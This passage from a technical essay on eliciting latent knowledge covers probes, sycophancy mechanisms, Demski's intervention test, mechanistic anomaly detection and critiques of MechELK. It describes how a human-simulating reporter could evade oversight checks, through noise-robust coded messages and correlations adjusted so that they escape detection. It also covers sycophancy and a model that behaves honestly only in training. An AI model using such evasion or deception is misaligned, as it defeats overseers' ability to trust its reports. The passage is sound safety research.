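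Reading too early is also risky. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4. But when the statements contained a negation, the probes from layers 4 to 10 classed true ones as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers didn't make this error. The early probes may have been detecting whether two things go together, such as a city and its country, regardless of the word "not". A rule that picks the earliest accurate layer would pick one of these early layers if developers measured accuracy only on statements without negation.

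### Whether the wrong answer depends on the right one

Some of Bob's rules give early layers an advantage. To decide whether Bob would accept $36 + 48 = 94$, a model can compute the correct sum, 84, raise its first digit and compare the result with 94, so the correct sum comes before Bob's verdict. All five arithmetic datasets work this way, and so does Jayabahu's game, where the answer to a rival is the opposite of the bit. But a model doesn't always need the truth to predict what an observer believes. With the careful robber, it can predict the belief from the tampering alone.

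Arithmetic can't explain the whole result, because a model can apply some of Bob's other rules without working out the correct answer. It can apply his hemisphere rule without considering latitude, yet the best method recovered 91% of the gap on that dataset. The best method recovered 98% on a dataset where Bob judges whether one sentence implies another by looking for words such as "not" and "never". The hemisphere prompts also ask whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the north, so they resemble a request to predict someone's belief.

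But the wrong answer may also come later because of how quirky models learn. They start with general knowledge from their original training, and Bob's rule is added to it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used such models to test ways of flagging unusual behaviour. The models often learned the correct answers first and Bob's errors afterwards, and some never learned to treat Bob differently. A predictor that learns about vaults and people together might not learn them in that order.

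Direct instructions to lie give less information about the order. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes could predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would output "true" or "false", with accuracy peaking around layer 14 both with and without an instruction to deceive. The paper suggests that a late stage changes the output word while the factual information remains, but acknowledges that probes can't prove this. On a true-or-false question, a probe trained on deceptive prompts can predict the lie by reading the truth and reversing it, so its success doesn't show whether the model represented the truth or the lie first.

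### When a person's opinion comes first

In sycophancy, a model abandons a correct answer to agree with a user, and the user's belief can enter the computation early. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave models science questions with four options. They kept questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong when the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)". One layer at a time, they then copied internal values from the run without the opinion into the run with it, changing only the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

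In Llama-3.1-8B, this started to restore the correct answer from around layer 12. As a control, Chen and colleagues changed the correct letter by swapping the letters on two options, without stating any opinion. Copying values into that run had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. So the user's opinion reached the last position about five layers before the answer did. A few components in the early layers carried the opinion, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy while barely reducing accuracy on questions without an opinion.

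A preference for early layers could therefore favour the user's belief over the truth, though this measurement covers only one position in the prompt. According to Chen and colleagues, the model answers by copying information from the position of the chosen option to the last position. The model could have identified the correct option at that option's position well before layer 17.

Other studies disagree on whether a model forms a preference for the correct answer before switching to the user's wrong one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that when the prompt included a user's wrong opinion, the model never strongly preferred the correct answer, and its preference moved towards the user's answer around layers 16 to 19. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found signs of a late override in two smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, the signal for the correct answer peaked 73%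 of the way through the network and then weakened. In Llama-3.1-70B, the signal was strongest in the last layer.

In the sycophancy experiments, the prompt also states the user's opinion, so the model only has to read it. Chen and colleagues made this harder by having the user describe an option without naming it, for example calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Eight of the ten most influential early components stayed the same. The model still didn't have to predict what the user believed. In the vault, it would have to work out what the person believes from the footage and anything else the person could see, and it might do this before or after working out where the diamond is.

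## Interventions the reporter defines, and comparing the reasons for its answers

The order in which a predictor computes things doesn't show which kind of reporter it has, so a researcher may have to return to changing the predictor's internal variables. That requires first finding the variable that represents the diamond. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to find it. A reporter that reads its answers from the predictor's state also determines which changes to that state would change its answers, and a researcher can use those changes as interventions.

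### Demski's procedure

The test, as Demski and the Alignment Research Center describe it, goes roughly like this:

1. A person questions the reporter about an ordinary case.
2. The person picks one question and an answer that the reporter didn't give. A random choice would also do.
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. The predictor recomputes every variable downstream of the change.
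5. The researcher resets the reporter, so that it keeps no memory of the change, and asks it further questions about the new state.
6. The person judges whether the replies are plausible.

In Demski's own version, the reporter edits the predictor directly, so no separate search is needed. With or without a search, a genuine change should be small. If the predictor has a variable for the diamond's location, changing that variable and recomputing its consequences leaves everything else the same. A reporter that can't track how the predictor works would need clumsier edits, which might change the forecast in ways unrelated to the request.

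The test could expose a simulator because the person knows what the change was. For example, the person could start with a case in which the diamond is plainly safe and ask for a state in which it is gone but the predicted video is the same. The person then knows that the diamond is gone, but the reporter has no record of the request. If the reporter simulates someone watching the video, it answers "safe", and the person marks the answer wrong.

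Staged thefts rely on a similar advantage, but people can stage only the thefts they know how to carry out. Here the person doesn't have to understand the theft. A better-informed simulated observer doesn't help the simulator, because even an expert with AI assistants wouldn't know about the request.

In the small vault model, the diamond starts in place with the camera uncovered, and the test is whether an intervention can make the reporter answer "gone" while the picture still shows a diamond. The direct reporter gives that answer once $S = 0$ and $T = 1$. The evidence-only simulator can't, because it always reports what the picture shows. The gated simulator can only if the researcher freezes the picture. The blended simulator still passes if the researcher sees only its more likely answer.

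Demski also considers a test that needs no reporter. In a computer model of a hurricane, changing the air pressure at one point has much the same effects as in the real storm, so a researcher could look for the part of a predictor that responds to changes the way a hurricane does. This works for a model that runs forward in time, but not for one that reasons backward from evidence. If a predictor infers an earlier break-in from a broken door, its representation of the door affects its representation of the break-in, the reverse of what happened in the world. Demski's procedure uses the reporter to translate first, and then compares causes and effects in human terms.

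The comparison still depends on the person's ideas about cause and effect, which may be worse than the predictor's. Demski suggests allowing for this by averaging over the causal models the person considers possible. A reporter whose answers fit only improbable models is probably a bad one.

### How a simulator can pass

Step 3 works best if each answer depends on a small, fixed set of variables. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this is generally true, because the predictor may store a fact in a different place each time. If an answer depends on variables scattered across the network, changing that answer without affecting others may be too difficult for anyone to run the test.

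The more serious counterexample is a reporter that recognises an altered state. It monitors one part of the predictor's state, which the Alignment Research Center calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If the signal has been altered, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of the request, and simulates a person who has watched the video and also been told about the request. Its answers are then consistent with each other, because a person who has been told that the diamond is gone can give a coherent explanation. Resetting the reporter doesn't help, because the coded description is in the predictor.

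The rule of making the smallest change even favours this reporter. Suppose the vault model has an extra variable $N$ that is always 0 in ordinary runs and has no effect on the picture. A simulator could answer according to the picture when $N = 0$ and answer "gone" when $N = 1$. The search can then get "gone" from the simulator without changing the picture by changing only $N$. To do the same with the direct reporter, it has to make two changes, removing the diamond and covering the camera.

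A reporter that makes its own edits can also pass by making larger changes than necessary. Asked for a state in which the diamond is gone, it could produce one in which the robber carries the diamond past the camera. A person watching would see the theft, so a simulator would answer correctly. A penalty on the size of the edit may be smaller than what the reporter gains by passing. Requiring the video to stay unchanged would rule out this kind of edit, but not a coded message.

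Demski noticed the problem of coded messages and pointed to a possible fix. A reporter that always reads its instructions from the same place is suspicious, so training could penalise that. But a coded message doesn't have to be in one place.

Another repair is to add a little random noise throughout the predictor after the edit, to try to erase any message. Developers would repeat this many times and penalise reporters whose answers change more often than when noise is added to an ordinary case. But a message can survive if it is repeated. If noise corrupts each copy independently with probability 10%, the majority of five copies is wrong less than 1% of the time. The penalty may even be larger for a direct reporter, whose answers ought to change if the noise changes what the predictor represents. A simulator's answers could stay the same if its message included a description of the original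 state.

Penalising the number of variables changed doesn't work alone either, because a message can fit in a single variable. Combining this penalty with noise is more promising, since the message needs extra copies to survive the noise and each copy adds to the penalty. But if the predictor's knowledge is scattered, a genuine change might involve thousands of variables, and a message with many copies would still receive a smaller penalty.

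Developers could also train several reporters and have one make the edit while another answers the questions. The second reporter wouldn't have learned the first one's code. If the answers reveal a simulator, developers can't tell which of the two is responsible, but penalising both would still favour direct reporters on average. This fails if the reporters all learn similar codes, or if one learns to decode another's.

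The compressor described earlier might also remove messages if one reporter edited the full state and another answered from the compressed version. But the first reporter could hide a message in changes that affect the forecast, which the compressor might have to keep. Training the two reporters together would also reward them for getting messages through. None of these repairs rules out cheating, though they all make it harder, which may be useful in practice.

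### Correlations between answers

Demski doesn't think interventions are the best way to define what a predictor knows. For example, a predictor might see someone push the first domino in a row and infer that the last one will fall. If someone then intervenes to hold up the last domino, the predictor still expects it to fall, because its evidence hasn't changed. By a counterfactual standard, the predictor never knew that the domino would fall. Demski prefers a standard based on conditional probabilities, under which a reporter is trustworthy about a fact if its statements correlate closely with that fact.

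Christiano and colleagues describe a way to check correlations among the reporter's own answers without editing the predictor. In their example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault's AI stops the theft. Over some set of inputs, the AI has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action sequences have a harmless-looking property, $X$, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera.

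The predictor has learned this, and given $X$ it puts the probability of tampering at 49%. The person notices $X$ but doesn't understand it, and still puts the probability of tampering at 1%. Both give the diamond a 1% chance of really being safe. So given $X$, the probability that the diamond looks safe is about 50% for the predictor and about 2% for the person.

The direct reporter passes on the predictor's probabilities and treats tampering and safety as independent. The simulator takes only the 50% chance that the diamond looks safe from the predictor, and uses the person's beliefs to explain why it would look safe. When the diamond looks safe, the person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator assigns each half of that 50%. The person rarely believes that both happened, because either one is enough to explain the picture.

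| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reporter | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

For the simulator, Christiano and colleagues put the chance of both at 0.5%, but that figure applies only when the diamond looks safe, which happens half the time. With or without adjusting for this, the simulator's answers have a strong negative correlation that the direct reporter's answers lack, and training could penalise that correlation.

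The two events may not actually be independent, since the AI might have the resources for only one of them. But the simulator's correlation is still more negative than the direct reporter's whenever the predictor assigns a higher probability than the person does to the diamond looking safe, given $X$. In other cases the simulator's correlation can be too positive. Developers therefore need to know whether the person's probability is too high or too low, which they can estimate by questioning the reporter on many inputs.

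A simulator can learn to hide the correlation. It would start from the person's beliefs, look for combinations of properties that the check would flag, and adjust its answers to offset them without changing its predictions about the video. For example, it could report tampering and safety independently, with a probability of 29.3% each. At least one of them would then be true 50% of the time, as the forecast requires, and both would be true 8.6% of the time, as expected for independent events. The check would flag nothing, even though the reporter would give the diamond a 29% chance of being safe and the predictor gives it only 1%. By overcorrecting, a simulator could even appear more consistent than a direct reporter.

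To do this, the simulator has to know which way the person is wrong. Running a huge predictor repeatedly to find this out might take more computation than direct translation. But a model only twice the size of the person's might reveal the same errors, and if the predictor is $10^{12}$ times the size of the person's model, running this smaller model many times takes very little computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues suspect that every check of this kind can be cheated somehow, since otherwise such checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They call the argument far from watertight.

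### Reasons for consistency

Two reporters can give equally consistent answers for different reasons. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. A predictor that forecasts the video correctly must have some internal structure that corresponds to this expectation, perhaps one neuron for each of the two facts and a large weight between them. A direct reporter's answers are consistent because they expose this structure, while a simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for a consistent story to explain the video. If the simulator has learned to cheat on the consistency checks, the reason its answers are consistent will often involve what the checks test for rather than a fact about the predictor.

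Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest training a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, meaning roughly a way of verifying that its answers will be consistent. The least informative reason comes from running the whole computation on many inputs and seeing that the answers are consistent. Pointing to the two neurons and the weight between them is much quicker. Training could favour reporters with simple reasons, or with reasons based on the predictor instead of the reporter. It could also compare how probable a reason would be for a reporter that correctly matched the predictor's concepts to the person's and for a random reporter. A simulator's consistency is little evidence of a correct match, because the search for a consistent story already accounts for it. In 2021 this approach excited Christiano and colleagues most, though they admitted that they couldn't say exactly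 what a reason was.

Shared upstream features make reasons harder to compare. Even an evidence-only simulator is consistent partly because the diamond in the predictor's model stays in place, which keeps the predicted video stable. World-consulting simulators are even harder to distinguish from the direct reporter. For example, the gated simulator reads $S$ as the direct reporter does while nothing covers the camera, so both are consistent for the same reason. Favouring reasons based on the predictor would not reject the gated simulator unless the comparison included cases where the camera was covered.

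### Looking for an abnormal reason

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center developed this idea into mechanistic anomaly detection, an approach to finding out why the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, and find an explanation of how the network arrives at that forecast. They would then check whether the same explanation applies to a new case. Formally, let $f(x)$ measure the behaviour of interest on input $x$, with average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ over these trusted cases. For a new input $x^*$, researchers would measure how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal explanation accounts for.

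A robber who replaced the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy would still produce an anomaly. Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because its atoms are in a stable arrangement that small disturbances don't upset. The theft is an enormous disturbance, and the picture stays the same only because the robber planned it that way.

The method would have to work even when the normal and abnormal cases involve the same parts of the network. One of the Alignment Research Center's examples is a model that predicts videos accurately during training only because this serves some other goal. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, its answers vary because its strategy varies. The features for its beliefs and its strategy are active in both cases, so a list of active features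 wouldn't separate them. Researchers would need to know which feature's variation changed the answers.

The same is true of the small vault model. The picture shows a diamond because $S = 1$ in ordinary cases and because $T = 1$ in a hidden theft. An explanation has to trace the picture back to $S$ and $T$ to reveal this difference. The evidence-only simulator copies the picture in both cases, so looking only at the reporter would show nothing unusual.

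The trusted cases may not all be clean, and the predictor may give tampering a small probability even in clean ones. The best explanation of the forecasts would then include tampering. The Alignment Research Center proposes choosing a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons. Any part of the explanation that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on trusted cases might be the good part. If any such part fails to account for a new case, the method flags the case as suspicious. This produces some false alarms. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common reasons why objects stay put, an explanation that omits any one of them still accounts for enough of the behaviour, so every case that depends on just one reason is flagged.

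Good plans can cause a worse kind of false alarm. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, then a clever defence that stops a thief is also a new reason for the diamond to look safe. The Alignment Research Center suggests using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both give normal readings because the diamond is there, whether nobody attempts a theft or the AI prevents one. A robber who fakes both readings makes them agree for a different reason. The method would allow an explanation that covers each reading separately but leaves out the robber as a reason for their agreement. This explanation still accounts for the agreement after a successful defence, but not when a robber fakes the readings.

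A shared upstream feature is useful here because the point where the two sensors' causal histories meet helps to identify the diamond. But the suggestion depends on an exact account of what an explanation is, and the Center put it aside until it had one.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) aims for a more practical measure by using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output on one input would change if training had given slightly more weight to another. If a trusted set of inputs has little influence on the output for a new input, the model may be using a different mechanism for it. The measure depends on whether the model uses the same parameters for both inputs. The model might use many of the same parameters for a real diamond and a faked picture of one, since both involve producing the image of a diamond, so strong influence wouldn't necessarily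 rule out tampering.

### Primes and Carmichael numbers

All of this assumes that if two mechanisms are different, some reasonably fast procedure can tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* questions this with an example from number theory. Fermat's primality test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

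that is, whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail after a try or two, but Carmichael numbers aren't prime and yet pass for every $a$.

The smallest Carmichael number is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. A number $n$ with no repeated prime factors passes the Fermat test for every $a$ if $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$ for each of its prime factors $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test doesn't show which of these reasons explains a pass.

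Suppose someone knows only Fermat's test, treats every number that passes it as prime, and has an AI search for a large prime with some further property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. A search for plans that make the diamond look safe could likewise return a plan that involves tampering. In the vault model, the analogous case would be a network that computed $O$ without computing $S$ or $T$ anywhere, so an experimenter would have no diamond variable to set.

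Better tests for primes exist, such as the Miller–Rabin test, which looks at intermediate steps of the calculation. When you divide by a prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 only if the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or $-1$. With $a = 2$ and $n = 561$, $2^{280}$ leaves a remainder of 1 but $2^{140}$ leaves 67, so 561 can't be prime. But nobody knows how to derive such a test automatically from Fermat's, and people had Fermat's test for centuries before they found the better ones. Gradient descent might likewise learn to produce the forecast without being able to learn what distinguishes a real diamond from a faked one.

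The Alignment Research Center knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient procedure can distinguish. Its post still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible circuit, and counterexamples are hard to look for without a precise definition of "different mechanisms".

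If the claim is false, training penalties and interpretability are at risk as well as anomaly detection. A penalty can't produce a direct reporter if gradient descent can't learn one, however much the penalty would favour it, and interpretability would have nothing to find. Such a predictor arguably doesn't know whether the diamond is safe, so the problem would no longer be one of eliciting knowledge, but the AI could still choose plans that tamper with the camera. The post's fallback options include making sensors so hard to fool that doing the task properly is easier than fooling them, and checking separately that the AI understands what its plans do.

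### Detectors on quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tried anomaly detection in 2025 on the quirky models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a faulty rule for "Bob". With only one name of each kind, a detector could succeed just by recognising the name, so the study used 32 names, and the models learned to treat 16 like Alice and 16 like Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with names they hadn't seen. On most datasets this was harder than with single names, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the name.

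Most of the detectors measured how far a model's internal values were from its values on trusted prompts. Others measured how much the output would change if part of the network took a different value, such as its average. The table shows AUROC scores averaged over the detectors. Guessing would again score 0.5.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
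| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic, where the best detectors were often perfect, but it was unreliable elsewhere. The failures on the hemisphere questions mean little, because Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of name differently there, so there was nothing to detect. But it had learned to do so on the population and sentiment questions, and the detectors still did little better than chance. The population questions also had an accidental flaw, because the correct answers were almost all "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one.

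Among the detectors that hadn't seen any test prompts in advance, the one with the highest average on Mistral scored 0.860 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.836 when they wouldn't. A detector that responds to the mechanism should do about equally well in both cases, since Bob follows his faulty rule even when it happens to give the right answer. A detector that responds to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name should also do about equally well in both, so we can't tell from these scores which of the two this detector responds to.

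The results are discouraging for mechanisms that share most of their features. No detector based on distance from the trusted prompts did well when the difference between Alice-like and Bob-like prompts accounted for less than 1% of the total variation in a layer's internal values. If a direct answer and an observer prediction come from nearly the same computation, the difference between them could easily be that small. Detectors that measured effects on the output did worse overall, but they sometimes scored modestly above chance where the distance-based ones did no better than guessing. Simple combinations of the two kinds didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

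### The programme in 2026

In 2022, using explanations to detect anomalies took up about a third of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) research. By 2026 it was an optional part of the plan in Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. According to Winer, nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while they study why models perform well. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a theorist who spent just over a year at ARC explains why they became sceptical of the whole agenda.

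The Center's researchers now mainly aim to estimate how often a model will behave in some way by analysing its weights, without assuming that it behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs. They want these estimates to be at least as good as those from running the model on random inputs with the same amount of computation. For simple networks with random weights, they have a method that often does better. They hope eventually to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure this way and train a model to reduce it. They wouldn't need a reporter for this, but they would still need a precise definition of failure. Winer notes that distinguishing an AI that makes the world good from one that makes the user think the world is good remains a real technical problem.

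Trained networks also have structure that random ones lack, and that structure may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. A network scrambled this way could contain a direct reporter or a simulator, and no analysis of the finished weights would show which. The Alignment Research Center plans to avoid this problem by recording each new piece of structure as it appears during training.

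## What interventions on language models have shown

Freezing the predicted picture exposes a human simulator only if the simulator uses that picture to predict what the observer believes. A network could instead start from the facts and check whether anything would keep the observer from knowing them, as the gated simulator does in the small vault model. Researchers can see which kind of calculation a trained language model uses by giving it a short story, asking what one of the characters believes, and changing the model's internal variables while it works out the answer.

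### Pushing a model towards a false belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tried this with BigToM, a collection of such stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version, but in the other she misses it and still believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

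Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a statement about the milk and trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes predicted whether Noor believed it no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

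A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Zhu and colleagues also pushed the activity of the most informative heads in various directions while the model chose between two answers about a character's belief. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right and the percentage of stories for which it got both versions right.

| Model and push | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions |
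|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no push | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, towards "believed but false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no push | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, towards "believed but false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

When a character had missed the change, Mistral usually answered as if the character knew the actual state of things. Pushing it towards the character's belief made little difference, but pushing it away from the truth raised its accuracy from 33% to 49%. A direction that tracks the facts can therefore affect what Mistral outputs about a belief. This could be because the observer prediction depends on the world state, or because Mistral answers a question about Noor's belief as if it were a question about the milk.

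When the character missed the change, the intervention raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 27 points, but the model got both versions right only 1 point more often. Much of the intervention's effect seems to have been to move the model from one answer to the other regardless of what the character had seen, so these results are weaker evidence than they look.

### Stored facts and a marker for what the character saw

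In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the whole calculation in models that answer such questions reliably, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They wrote their own stories because changing one fact in a BigToM story can make the rest incoherent. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Some versions add whether each can see what the other does. When asked what Bob believes is in the cup, the model should answer "coffee" if he can see Carla and "unknown" if he can't. Llama-3-70B got about 95% of questions right without the sentences about who can see whom, and 92% with them. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly before any intervention.

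Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which encodes whether it came first or second in the story. At the position of each drink, the model also stores the IDs of the character and container that go with it. When the question names Bob and the bottle, the model copies their IDs to the end of the prompt and uses them to find the ID of the matching drink. It then uses that ID to fetch the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

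One experiment shows especially clearly that the model uses a reference before it fetches the word. In the original story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the answer was "coffee". In another story, the answer was "tea", which came first. Prakash and colleagues copied the internal values at the last position of the prompt from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because it had already fetched the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", so the copied values must have held something like "the first drink" and not the word "tea".

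Prakash and colleagues then changed what a character could see. The original story said that the character couldn't observe the other one, and the model answered "unknown". When they copied in the internal values of a sentence that said the opposite, at any layer from 10 to 23, the answer changed to the drink the character would have seen. That sentence mentions no drink, so the edit presumably let the model retrieve one it had already stored. They think the visibility sentence brings forward the ID of the observed character, but their stories have only two characters, which is too few to confirm this.

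In these stories, the model builds a belief from the stored facts and a marker for what the character saw. This resembles the gated simulator, except that the model answers "unknown" for a character who can't see the cup, whereas the gated simulator reports the false picture. The BigToM stories are closer, because a barista who doesn't see the milk being swapped has a definite false belief. When Prakash and colleagues exchanged the visibility information between true-belief and false-belief versions, Llama-3-70B reported the other state in the story, such as oat milk instead of almond milk. The marker seems to select which of two stored states the model reports. Prakash and colleagues describe their BigToM results as preliminary, because those stories don't allow most of the other experiments.

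The prompts made this calculation easier to find by telling the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and by stating who could observe whom. A predictor in the vault would have to infer that a fake was covering the camera. The questions were also explicitly about beliefs, whereas a human simulator gives an observer's belief when the question is about the diamond. These experiments don't show a model doing that, but they do show that a trained network can predict an observer's belief without first constructing a separate picture of what the observer sees. A test that freezes this picture could miss a simulator that reused the same calculation.

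### What each kind of patching changes

Prakash and colleagues mainly used activation patching, which replaces the activations at a chosen layer and position with those from a run on another input and lets the model recompute everything downstream. The usual measure is the change in an answer's probability, or how often the answer changes.

Replacing all the values at a position also replaces whatever else the model stores there. To change less, a researcher can replace only some directions. If $h_o$ is the vector of values from the original run, $h_c$ is the vector from the other run, and $W$ is a projection onto the chosen directions, the new vector is

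$$h_{new} = W h_c + (I - W)\,h_o$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. Everything outside the chosen directions keeps its original value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat activation patching as another name for interchange intervention. In practice, researchers usually use the term "interchange intervention" when they have a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. They make the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm and check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two answers match. In the tea story, the hypothesis predicted "beer", so the result was much more informative than a mere change of answer would have been.

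Path patching measures how one component of a network, the sender, affects another, the receiver, along a single route. The researcher first reruns the original input with the sender's value taken from the other input and everything else that feeds the receiver frozen at its original value. The researcher records what the receiver computes, then runs the original input again with the receiver set to that value and lets the later variables recompute. Any change in the output came through the chosen route. When the diamond is the sender, the reporter is the receiver and the predicted picture is frozen, this measures the diamond's direct effect on the reporter. The gated simulator passes this test while the camera is uncovered.

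Freezing can also reveal an influence that recomputing hides. Prakash and colleagues copied the ordering IDs of the characters and containers from a story that introduced them in the opposite order. The model answered with the other drink when they froze the values stored at the drinks, but its answer didn't change when they let it recompute those values. With recomputing, the IDs stored at the drinks changed in the same way as the IDs in the question, so they still matched. An experimenter who only let the model recompute them might have concluded that the order didn't matter.

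Activation patching and interchange interventions can both make the joint change that separates the direct reporter from every simulator in the small vault model. The researcher starts with a run in which the diamond is in place and the camera is uncovered, then copies in "diamond absent" from a run with an open theft and "camera covered" from a run in which a fake hides a diamond that is still there. The predictor then recomputes the picture. A person watching either source run would be right about the diamond, so the researcher can put the network into the state of a hidden theft without having an example of one. As before, this works only if the two copied values carry no other information.

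Path patching can make the joint change too, if the researcher sends both values to the reporter, but the result then depends on the original run. If the diamond was in place, the test works because the frozen picture already shows a diamond, as it would after a hidden theft. If the original run was an open theft, covering the camera is the only change needed. The gated simulator then outputs "safe" if the picture is recomputed. If the picture is frozen, it still shows an empty pedestal despite the cover, so the simulator outputs "gone", like the direct reporter.

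Covering the camera inside a real network might also require changing the network in more than one place. Prakash and colleagues found that editing only the visibility sentence stopped working after layer 23, and editing only the question and answer positions started working after layer 31. Between those layers, neither edit alone had the full effect, but making both edits did. They suggest that the model holds two copies of the visibility marker, one at the sentence and one at the later positions, and that the copies have to match before the model can use them. A researcher who changed only one copy at layer 27 could wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on what the character saw.

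### MechELK and tests by output effect

A simpler test measures only whether changing a feature makes the right answer more likely. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes this test the central step of a method for extracting knowledge that a language model has but doesn't express.

The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's internal values as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Park and colleagues append each possible answer to the question and find the 20 features that differ most between the right answer and the wrong ones. They choose the layer by activation patching, copying in values from the prompt that contains the right answer and looking for the layer where this raises the answer's probability most. Each candidate feature then gets a score. If $h$ is the model's internal state at that layer, $v$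 is the feature's direction and $y^*$ is the right answer, the score is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{P(y^* \mid h + \epsilon v) - P(y^* \mid h - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}$$

Park and colleagues treat a feature as genuine knowledge if it scores above 0.15. They add up the directions of these features, weighted by score, and push the model along the total by $\epsilon = 0.1$. They then record its answer.

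The baselines were a linear probe and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation consistently. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), the quirky models described earlier, and 400 scenarios about models that hide information they have. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method recovered the right answer from Llama-3-8B.

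| Benchmark | Linear probe | CCS | MechELK |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 68.4 | 74.2 | 82.3 |
| Quirky models | 71.3 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| Hidden knowledge | 62.1 | 67.3 | 81.2 |

The detailed results average about 83.4% for MechELK and 74.0% for CCS across all six combinations of model and benchmark, but Park and colleagues report averages of 84.7% and 78.5%. On TruthfulQA, MechELK wrongly detected hidden knowledge in 12.7% of the cases without any, compared with 28.4% for the probe. Leaving out the score raised that rate to 24.3% and lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 76.1%, so the score helps on these benchmarks.

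But the procedure uses the right answer at every stage. It selects features by comparing the right answer with the wrong ones, keeps those that raise the right answer's probability, and then pushes the model towards them. A high accuracy may therefore show mainly that researchers can steer the model to an answer they have already chosen. A useful control would be to put a wrong answer in place of $y^*$ and see how often the same procedure "recovers" it. Park and colleagues claim to prove that a feature above the threshold implies latent knowledge, but their proof shows only that a small push makes the right answer more likely. It doesn't show that a larger push would make it the most likely answer, or that the model had the information to begin with. The procedure also couldn't be used to detect a hidden theft, because nobody could supply the right answer.

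Even with the right answer available, the score can't identify what a feature represents. Suppose a reporter reads a single feature $x$ and answers "safe" with probability

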